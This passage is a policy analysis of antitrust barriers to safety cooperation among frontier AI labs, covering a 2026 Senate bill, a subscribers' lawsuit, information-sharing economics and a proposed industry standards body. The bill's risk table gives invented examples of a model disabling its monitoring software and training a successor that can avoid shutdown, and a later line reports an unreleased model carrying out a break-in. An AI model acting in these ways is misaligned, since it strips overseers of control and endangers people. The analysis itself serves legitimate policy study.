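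The 2015 law probably already covers some AI threats, such as hackers' attempts to steal a model's weights, which look like ordinary cyber threats. A warning that a model can help design a biological weapon is different, because nobody need be attacking a computer system. Distillation is less clear-cut, because the law excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. Felstead sees some merit in applying the law to AI safety research, but thinks Congress should remove the doubt about whether it applies.

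The law is also temporary. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that it would expire on 30 January 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A July summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, states that current law permits cyber threat-sharing, which suggests Congress had extended it again. It is unclear whether the law was still in force in December, so a lab's lawyer would have to check before relying on it.

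### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would give AI developers similar protection. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, led the bill in the House. It covers six risks. The examples here are invented.

| Covered risk | Example |
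| --- | --- |
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran stealing, distilling, weaponising or developing AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | A state-controlled company copies a model to build hacking tools |
| Substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model explains how to produce a toxin |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | An agent shuts down part of a power grid |
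| A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system | A model disables the software that monitors it |
| AI improving itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model trains a successor that can avoid shutdown |
| Weak protection against unauthorised access, where this creates a substantial risk of any of the above or serves one of the four countries | An intruder hides a back door in a model |

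The list covers most of what the labs describe as catastrophic risk, but leaves out ordinary fraud and many other common kinds of misuse.

Organisations could share information or assistance to deal with a covered risk, provided they acted in good faith and solely for that purpose. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The recipient would have to use what it received for the same purpose and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The protection would also cover organisations other than labs, so a bank could use it to report a dangerous fault to several developers at once.

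**Coordinated delay.** Organisations could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the restriction. The bill doesn't require the department's approval or a waiting period, so labs could start the delay the same day. It also sets no maximum length for the delay. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might not know why a model was late, or that rivals had agreed to hold theirs back too.

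A company that was sued would have to prove that it had, more likely than not, acted in good faith and solely to reduce a covered risk. The bill lets only an "insubstantial part" of the conduct serve any other purpose. This could be hard to prove in cases of distillation, which also costs the labs revenue. If the labs' internal emails mentioned lost sales far more often than hacking, the plaintiff would use them as evidence of a commercial motive. The protection is also an affirmative defence, which a company raises only after it has been sued. A dispute about motive could take years, so labs might still incur much of the expense they now fear.

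The new bill's sharing clause doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. The 2015 law has a similar list of exclusions, which also covers exchanges of customer lists and of plans for future competition. The new bill leaves those two out. Omitting them makes sense, because a warning about a suspicious account concerns a customer and an agreed delay concerns future plans, but it also removes two protections against collusion.

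The exclusion of boycotts is a problem for joint countermeasures. Labs could warn each other about a reseller, but an agreement to cut it off might count as a boycott. They could argue that the agreement limits the "use" of AI and so falls under the delay clause, which has no such exclusion. But they would then have to notify the Justice Department before closing any accounts.

The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose. The court could also stop an arrangement with a genuine purpose if the attorney general showed that it was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, if American labs agreed to pause for a year, the government could argue that the pause would help a Chinese developer overtake them. An administration that sees AI as a race with China could make the same argument against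 almost any long delay.

Sen. Adam Schiff's office presents the bill mainly as a response to Chinese distillation. The office's summary of what companies could do covers sharing and assistance but omits coordinated delay, the bill's biggest change to existing law. The office lists Google, several technology groups and the Law Reform Institute among the supporters.

The sponsors first filed a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the Senate set it aside for possible later consideration (Congressional Record, 13 July 2026). That version protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies" on delay, while the later bill explicitly protects agreements. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The stand-alone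 bill went to committee. In mid-November the Chamber's contributors were still debating whether Congress should create an exemption.

### Who opposes an exemption, and why

On 15 September, three days after Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while an exemption let the established companies work together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set AI policy.

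Ferguson may be open to some guidance on cooperation. As a commissioner in 2024, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. His September remarks were about requests for an exemption combined with regulation, so we can infer little from them about how he would treat one lab warning another about a hacker.

The administration has taken a similar position. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that the exemption would protect established companies from competitors. Yet in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. It apparently supports joint action to protect American models from copying, but not an agreement among American companies to slow down.

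Republican senator Josh Hawley told a congressional hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and suggests a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. This suspicion is reasonable when a company asks for permission to do something already legal, but less convincing for coordinated delay, where the legal danger is real. The scope of the request also matters. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is much less than permission to slow development together.

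The antitrust experts in the Chamber's November poll were less hostile but mostly reached the same conclusion about an exemption. One wanted government regulation of frontier models, because the major developers had shown that their incentives didn't ensure safety. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety within existing law. Several preferred guidance to an exemption, one of them because outdated guidance is easier to amend or withdraw, an advantage when the technology develops so quickly. One favoured a business review letter but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. The Chamber didn't name the contributors it quoted, so readers can't check whether any of them advise AI companies.

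### Legal routes that already exist

Miller argues that the debate about an exemption makes existing law seem more restrictive than it is. Labs have at least five legal routes to more cooperation, though each has limits:

| Route | What the labs gain | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department business review | A statement of whether the department intends to sue | Often takes months and doesn't bind private plaintiffs |
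| Research contract under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason applies, and labs that notify the agencies can avoid triple damages | Excludes agreements to restrict output |
| Standards organisation under the same Act | Similar protection for the organisation | Doesn't extend to the companies that take part |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence against antitrust claims | The government must start and supervise it |
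| Joint request for a new law | Antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby together | Congress has to act |

The research law would probably cover two labs that jointly design a test or exchange results. Felstead points out that its protection requires a contract, and Just Security considers that requirement unsuitable for researchers who need to compare findings quickly. But the FMF's members have shown that they can sign one agreement and exchange findings under it for years. A contract is a bigger obstacle for a small company outside the FMF. Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses in response to a specific danger, with a time limit and a review.

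The Defense Production Act comes closest to what Amodei requested, which was for the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. The government used the Act in August 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials must first find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. An administration that regards the labs' request as an attempt to keep out competitors seems unlikely to use the Act to let them coordinate a slowdown. It might be more willing to let them coordinate against distillation.

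### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The Associated Press reports that the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions.

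The complaint alleges that most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his proposal and the leaders of the other companies publicly supported it. It also cites the July statement in which lab employees described the pressure not to slow down alone. The subscribers object to rivals replacing individual responsibility with what they call "collective restraint". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that private agreements between profit-seeking companies could let AI escape human control.

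The companies didn't immediately respond to questions about the suit the next day. At that stage, the nationwide class was only proposed, and no judge had ruled on the claims.

On the facts in the news report, the subscribers have a difficult case. Under *Twombly*, they must give the court reason to believe that the companies made a deal. Four executives publicly agreeing that the industry should slow down is weaker evidence of a deal than a promise between their companies would be. Amodei also wrote that cooperation would need government help, which suggests he didn't think he already had an agreement. The private talks about a standards body could provide more evidence, depending on what the companies discussed. The subscribers would also have to prove a loss, perhaps by showing that a better model would have arrived sooner without the alleged deal.

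Even a weak suit can make lawyers more cautious. Private plaintiffs filed this one within a week, and no statement from the FTC or the Justice Department could have stopped them. That supports Just Security's argument that guidance alone isn't enough. But the suit is about slowing development, so it gives labs little new reason to fear sharing a jailbreak.

A public statement can lead to an FTC case even without an agreement. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts for newspapers, over an earnings call in which its chief executive had described how a price war with its only rival could end. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, although it didn't allege that the rival had accepted. The FTC relied on a law that private plaintiffs can't use, so the subscribers would still need to prove an agreement. But the case gives lawyers a reason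 to review an essay like Amodei's before publication.

### How strong is the evidence of deterrence?

Most of the evidence that antitrust law deters labs consists of statements by people who would benefit from a change in the law or who have campaigned for one:

| Evidence | Source's position |
| --- | --- |
| The FMF's director told Congress that antitrust concerns had limited discussion of distillation | The FMF's members would gain legal protection |
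| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have asked for government action | All three are possible defendants |
| Lab employees say off the record that lawyers discourage cooperation | Just Security reported it, and its authors' institute helped with the bill |
| The Institute for Law & AI predicted that lawyers would block cooperation | A research group with no obvious commercial stake |
| The 2014 agencies found that companies hesitated to share cyber threats | No commercial stake, but the finding predates today's labs |

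The labs may be right that antitrust law discourages cooperation, even though they have an interest in saying so. The people who know what a lab's lawyers have blocked mostly work at the lab, and confidentiality rules usually prevent them from publishing the legal advice. Andreessen Horowitz, whose start-ups compete with the leading labs, also wrote that legal uncertainty discourages exchanges about misuse, although it wanted a safe harbour for small companies. RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks have asked the agencies for guidance too. Their requests show that people outside the industry find the concern credible, but include no example of a lawyer stopping an exchange.

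The director's testimony is the most specific evidence because it names a subject that the FMF's members avoided. But the members were already exchanging signs of copying by then, so legal doubt seems to have limited their cooperation without preventing it.

The FMF's sharing agreement, the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, and their talks with Google about a standards body all happened without the July bill. Each also came either after the agencies had decided to withdraw their guidelines or while the guidelines' protection was of little use to the labs. The year that the FMF spent preparing its agreement is probably a fair example of the delay that legal doubt causes, although confidentiality and technical details would have taken some of that time anyway.

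Labs could provide better evidence without revealing legal advice. Each could report how many warnings its researchers wanted to send to rivals in a year, how many its lawyers refused, and how long the lawyers took to approve the rest. If lawyers refused 40 of 100 warnings, that would be a strong argument for new legal protection. If they approved 98 within a day, the labs would need another explanation for sharing so little.

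## Obstacles that antitrust reform would leave in place

If Congress removed all antitrust risk, a lab could warn its rivals about an attacker without asking its lawyers about the Sherman Act. It would still have to spend staff time on the warning, reveal something to competitors about how its models work, and trust them not to leak it. Other laws would still apply, and some important developers would not receive the warning. Just Security calls antitrust fears a central deterrent but accepts that "competitive pressures and personal rivalries" may also limit cooperation.

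### Why a lab might only listen

Suppose five labs can each send one useful warning a month. A lab that sends a warning loses 3 points, for the analyst's time and whatever the warning reveals, while the other four labs gain 2 points each from reading it, or 8 in total.

| Other labs that share | Lab A's result if it shares | Lab A's result if it only receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
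| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |

If all five labs share their warnings, each gains 5 points. But whatever the others do, Lab A is 3 points better off withholding its own warning. The other labs have the same incentive to "free ride", as economists call it, so all five may stay silent and gain nothing.

A membership rule that gives warnings only to labs that contribute can change Lab A's choice. Lab A then gets 5 points by sharing alongside the four others and nothing by staying silent. But enough labs have to take part, because Lab A would still lose a point by sharing if only one other lab did. A lab could also satisfy the rule by sending jailbreaks that anyone can find on social media, which would lose it nothing and help nobody.

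Repeated dealing also helps, as it does with testing. If the labs all stop sharing for good once they catch one withholding warnings, that lab gains 3 points once and loses 5 in every later month. Sharing is then the better choice if, each month, the chance that their dealings continue for another month is at least 37.5 per cent. But the other labs can't see a warning that was never sent, and if they take five months to notice, the chance has to be at least 82 per cent. The labs could keep a record of who sends useful warnings, but a lab that hides its attacks would look the same as one that has had none.

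The lab with the strongest model has the least reason to stay, because the warnings it gets back are the least useful to it. If each warning is worth only half a point to it, it gains 2 points from the four other labs, gives up 3, and does better by leaving. The others could each transfer half a point to it and still be better off, if they could agree on what a warning is worth.

These figures can make sharing look harder than it is. A disaster at one lab may bring public anger or strict regulation on every lab, so a lab can benefit when a rival fixes a weakness. If that benefit were worth 4 points to Lab A, the lab would send the warning even if it got nothing back. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish threat reports that their rivals can read for free. Free riding is most likely when a warning takes a lot of work or gives away something valuable.

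### Evidence from computer security

Economists studied this problem in computer security long before AI labs faced it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that can share what they learn about attacks. Each company spends less on its own security when it shares, because it can rely partly on the others' findings. Security can still improve overall, but without an incentive to contribute, each company tries to use the others' findings while withholding its own, and they all invest too little in security.

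*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reached a more hopeful result with a model in which companies also compete for customers. In the model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is more valuable in industries where customers can easily switch products, and it benefits large companies more than small ones. The leading AI labs fit both conditions quite well, so the model gives some reason to expect them to cooperate, though it suggests small developers would gain less.

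Both results come from mathematical models. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* also uses a model that simulates the decisions of managers and security staff. Direct tests are difficult because researchers can't count the warnings that companies keep to themselves.

The best real-world evidence comes from the US government's automated scheme for sharing information about cyber threats. The volume shared collapsed between 2020 and 2022, and The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 over the same period. Volume recovered from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024, according to HSToday's *OIG*. But a single company supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. All the other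 participants together supplied perhaps 1 to 2 million, not much more than the 2023 total.

The dependence on one contributor is well documented, and free riding is a plausible cause, but poor management or the loss of one large participant would also produce this pattern. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the inspector general blamed a lack of outreach. Other sharing has gone better. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes a joint review by the inspectors general of the intelligence community and six departments, which found sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity law adequate.

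### Secrets in a safety report

Suppose Lab A finds that its unreleased model can break into a simulated bank, and traces the ability to a month of practice on 10,000 computer-generated networks. A full report would help rivals check their own models for the same danger, but they would also learn that Lab A has a new model, roughly how good it is, and how to get the same result. If Lab A left out the method, rivals would still learn that one exists, which might prompt them to look for it.

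Labs withhold technical details for competitive reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. That report was public, but outsiders have no similar record of what labs leave out of private warnings. The Frontier Model Forum writes that it designed its channel to protect intellectual property, so its members presumably saw a risk of exposing it.

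The FMF's ban on using a rival's findings to improve products is hard to enforce. Companies planning a merger often handle a similar problem with a "clean team", a small group that sees the other company's data but doesn't set prices or design products. A lab could do the same for capability findings, but the people who can judge a hacking capability are often the ones the lab needs for its next model, and they may later take a job with a rival.

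Lab A could instead give its test to a neutral body such as CAISI, which would run it on every lab's models and tell each lab only its own result. The rivals would then learn a lot about their own models and little about Lab A's. But CAISI would need access to unreleased models, and each lab can currently refuse it.

### Findings that could help attackers

A lab also has to consider what would happen if a warning leaked beyond the other labs. Suppose each company that holds a dangerous file has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it within a year. If six companies hold the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent, and if 20 hold it, about 18 per cent. Warning more labs lets more of them fix the weakness, but it also gives attackers more chances to get the file.

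Leaks of this kind have happened in ordinary software. Microsoft gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from this programme for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. In August 2025 Microsoft restricted the information it gives some Chinese companies, after suspicions that a leak had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software. A similar leak could plausibly happen among AI labs, though none from the FMF has become public.

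Labs can reduce the risk by sending details only to the labs that need them. A central office could try a new jailbreak on all six members' models and, if it worked on two, send it only to the members that own those models. But that office would hold every member's most serious findings, which would make it an attractive target for spies.

A common severity rating would help labs decide how widely to share a finding. The Frontier Model Forum released a rating system in November, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, but it covers only hacking. The organisation still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Sharing biology findings probably requires even more caution, because a leaked software flaw loses most of its value once users install the fix,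 while a leaked method for making a toxin stays useful.

### Privacy, export controls and lawsuits

**Privacy.** Just Security cites a list by the Center for a New American Security, a research group, of information that labs could share to stop distillation: account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and hashed prompts. Some of these can identify people. Under the EU's data protection law, a hashed email address is still personal data if the recipient can match it to someone. Network security can be a legitimate reason to use such data, but a lab must show that sharing is necessary and doesn't unfairly override the user's interests. Fines for the most serious violations can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue.

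If a lab removes everything that identifies a user, other labs may be unable to find the same attacker among their own customers. As a compromise, the 2015 cybersecurity law requires companies to remove only the personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. In return, it overrides other US laws and protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing. Just Security describes the July 2026 bill's protections only in terms of antitrust, so the bill would probably leave privacy claims untouched. Neither the 2015 law nor the bill can override European rules.

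**Export controls.** US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person works in California. Most jailbreaks probably aren't controlled technology, but a detailed account of how a model helps build a weapon might be. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what labs can share under both export control and antitrust law. The rules generally don't apply to published information, so a lab could avoid the problem by publishing its finding, but that would make a dangerous finding available to anyone who wanted to misuse it. Officials could instead approve a standing list of companies and the types of information they can share, but they would have to keep it up to date, and a later administration could withdraw it.

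**Lawsuits.** A message that reads "our filter missed this for six weeks" is useful to rivals, but also to a lawyer representing someone who was harmed in those six weeks. American plaintiffs can usually demand relevant documents, including messages sent to competitors. Federal rules of evidence limit the use of later repairs as proof of negligence, but they don't generally protect a written account of what went wrong. The FMF's issue brief raises the fear of liability but gives no example of a warning that ended up in court.

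Hospitals, like AI labs, worried that sharing reports of their errors would expose them to lawsuits. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals send reports of medical errors to registered patient safety organisations and keeps those reports out of most lawsuits. Patients can still use their medical records as evidence. A similar law for AI labs could make their warnings more candid, but it would have to keep the original logs available to courts, because someone harmed by a model may have no other evidence.

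**Disclosure by the government.** Meserole also asked for clarity on when information that labs volunteer to the government could become public. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts confidential business information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in 2019. Congress could add a specific exemption for AI safety findings, as it did for cyber threat indicators in 2015. But the public would then have even less information. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Smaller labs therefore didn't know which models the framework covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access.

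### Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum

In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's list of announcements showed no new members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. By early December, there was no sign that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, had joined. Thinking Machines and Nvidia in the United States, Mistral in France, and all the Chinese labs were also outside the forum.

Some of these companies cooperate elsewhere. In July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models and shared security tools. Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* that more than 30 companies joined. SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines were among the founders, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The White House accord in September created another group. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This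 is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but didn't sign.

| Company | FMF | Open Secure AI Alliance at launch | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia, SpaceXAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | No | No | No |

Antitrust law doesn't explain this split, since all three groups bring competitors together. Axios suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone running a model. The Next Web reports that the alliance warned regulators against concentrating "power, dependence and vulnerability in a few closed providers", a description that fits several FMF members.

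**Small firms.** Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets conditions that a small developer could struggle to meet. A member must support outside research, help fund the organisation for at least three years, and show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release. The Forum plans to share information with some non-members, and a cheaper class of membership could let small firms receive urgent warnings. But these firms would have fewer attacks to report in return, and each new recipient would add to the risk of a leak. The July bill would protect small firms that share information, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to share with them.

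A warning helps open-weight developers most before they release a model. If another lab tells SpaceXAI about a jailbreak while Grok runs only on SpaceXAI's servers, SpaceXAI can repair its filter the same day. SpaceXAI plans to publish the weights of its Grok models, according to The Next Web, and it won't be able to repair copies that people have already downloaded. Closed labs could share findings with open-weight developers before each release, but they would have to reveal dangerous capabilities to a company that might still publish the model, and users could remove any refusals the company added.

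**Chinese labs.** American labs have an interest in warning Chinese developers about some dangers. If a jailbreak gets a Chinese model to explain how to make a pathogen, the people it endangers may be American, and an attacker will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. But American labs accuse several Chinese developers of copying their models, and the US government placed Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, on a trade blacklist in January 2025. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days. If that duty covers AI models, which is unclear, a private warning to a Chinese lab could soon reach the Chinese state.

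Contacts between Chinese and Western AI experts have mostly involved researchers discussing general risks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts, including some from Tsinghua University, twice in Geneva in 2023. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have also met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, Zhipu AI signed the same safety commitments in Seoul as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The commitments included working toward information sharing but set up no channel for it.

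No American lab has announced that it exchanges threat signals with a Chinese one, and relations between the two governments do little to encourage it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) covers six weeks in which AI executives joined the G7 leaders in France and the United Nations held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. Such meetings can produce common principles, but they aren't designed for sharing jailbreaks on the day they are found.

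American and Chinese labs can still publish general methods, such as how to train a filter or keep a test agent off the internet. American researchers can also download Chinese open-weight models, test them without permission and send the developer what they find. Neither approach needs a treaty or much trust. But labs can't safely publish a working biological jailbreak, and a Chinese lab may doubt the motives of an American company that sends it one privately.

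## Whether an industry body can hold its members to safety standards

A lab can ignore a warning, but a safety standard is useful only if labs have to follow it, even when that delays a model they badly want to release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry body that would write such standards. Stockbrokers, chemical companies and nuclear operators have tried to police themselves, and their records give some idea of what the labs' body would need in order to enforce its standards.

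### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July 2026. The proposal called on the United States to establish a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Industry would provide most of the money. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". Labs would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The body would eventually write tests that the labs hadn't seen, and could coordinate a slowdown if the danger seemed serious enough.

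*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) lists Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who praised the idea. Three days later, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to a Bloomberg report cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. But federal involvement stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against such a body.

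In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. Almost all further details come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, whose account other outlets repeated. The sources said the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

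The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn published a detailed summary of that account. In it, 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, writes that the White House had drafted an executive order for a public-private body, which stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly objected. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. The summary gives SAFA four tasks:

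- supporting tests by outsiders before a lab deploys a model
- writing rules for how labs report safety and security incidents
- setting out how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

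SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need an evaluation. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The rules for membership were still undecided.

The people discussed for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He advised the White House on AI until June 2026 and was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible science adviser. If she took the post and METR applied to become a certified auditor, she would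 have to stay out of the decision on its application.

The most important gap is enforcement. Stan points out that nobody had set out what SAFA could do to a lab that broke its rules. By early December there was no public sign that SAFA had launched, appointed a leader or published a standard. The six companies that signed the White House accord had promised to hire external auditors by 31 December, so they will probably have to choose them before SAFA has decided what qualifies an auditor.

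### What FINRA can do to a broker

FINRA's authority comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. Until Congress changed the law in 1983, a firm could instead answer directly to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and a firm it expels generally can't keep dealing with the public.

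| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law requiring it |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Government supervision | The SEC approves its rules and reviews its penalties | None planned |
| Access to evidence | Members must hand over records | Labs decide whom to let in |
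| Board | Public members outnumber those from the industry | Undecided |

In July, according to Axios, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted a body that could limit access to dangerous systems. SAFA has not been reported to have that power.

SAFA could gain some power through contracts in which members agree in advance to pay fines, but the fines would have to be large. Suppose a lab can earn an extra $150 million by skipping three weeks of required testing, and SAFA catches half of such violations. The fine would have to exceed $300 million to make cheating unprofitable. FINRA's largest fine, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was $57 million. A lab facing a fine that large might leave SAFA, whereas a broker that leaves FINRA loses its business with the public.

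Expulsion from SAFA would matter to a lab only if it needed to be a member. Large customers could insist on a SAFA certificate, and cloud companies could refuse to host models without one, though a joint refusal would raise the same antitrust problems that standards have raised in other industries. The FTC could also act against a lab that falsely claimed to meet SAFA's standards, because US law forbids deceptive claims to consumers.

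Certifiers can break their promises too. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, of skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised. If SAFA certifies auditors, somebody will need to check that it reviews their work.

Even FINRA's powers have limits. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through the firm's investment advisory business, a side of the firm FINRA had no authority to inspect. A standards body that reviews models just before release would have a similar blind spot during internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's internal tests, and an unreleased model carried out most of it.

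If SAFA had legal powers, it would probably lose the independence from government that its founders reportedly plan. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine was likely to show that a private body can't exercise that much government power unsupervised.

The comparison with brokers also understates the security problem. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that FINRA's inspections have never produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every leading lab's models would routinely produce such secrets, giving foreign spies good reason to attack it.

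### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide was the plant's majority owner, and the disaster made the chemical industry fear strict new laws. In 1988 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian producers had started three years earlier.

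The association required all its members to take part. They promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with neighbours. But companies reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results by following roughly 1,500 US chemical companies, most of them non-members, from 1987 to 1996. They used a federal inventory in which plants report their toxic emissions, and gave more weight to more poisonous substances. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit.

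Suppose a typical paint factory with 200 workers emits 100 units, and a Responsible Care member's factory of the same size emits 130, which is 30 per cent more than expected. If the programme worked, gaps like this should have shrunk faster at members' factories than at other companies'.

King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme's members improved faster than other companies, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies that joined had also tended to pollute more than similar companies that didn't. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

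Companies chose whether to belong to the association, so the members in their comparison may have differed from non-members in ways that the data didn't capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in two studies of the years 1988 to 2001. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that the programme reduced accidents by about 69 per cent.

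One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary AI body might do fairly well at stopping agents from damaging a lab's own systems, and much worse at preventing misuse that harms people outside the lab.

The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, so these studies describe an earlier and weaker version of the programme. In *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003), Lenox and Jennifer Nash studied penalties more directly by comparing programmes run by four trade associations. They found that programmes without penalties could attract the more polluting companies, while one that expelled companies for breaking its rules avoided this problem.

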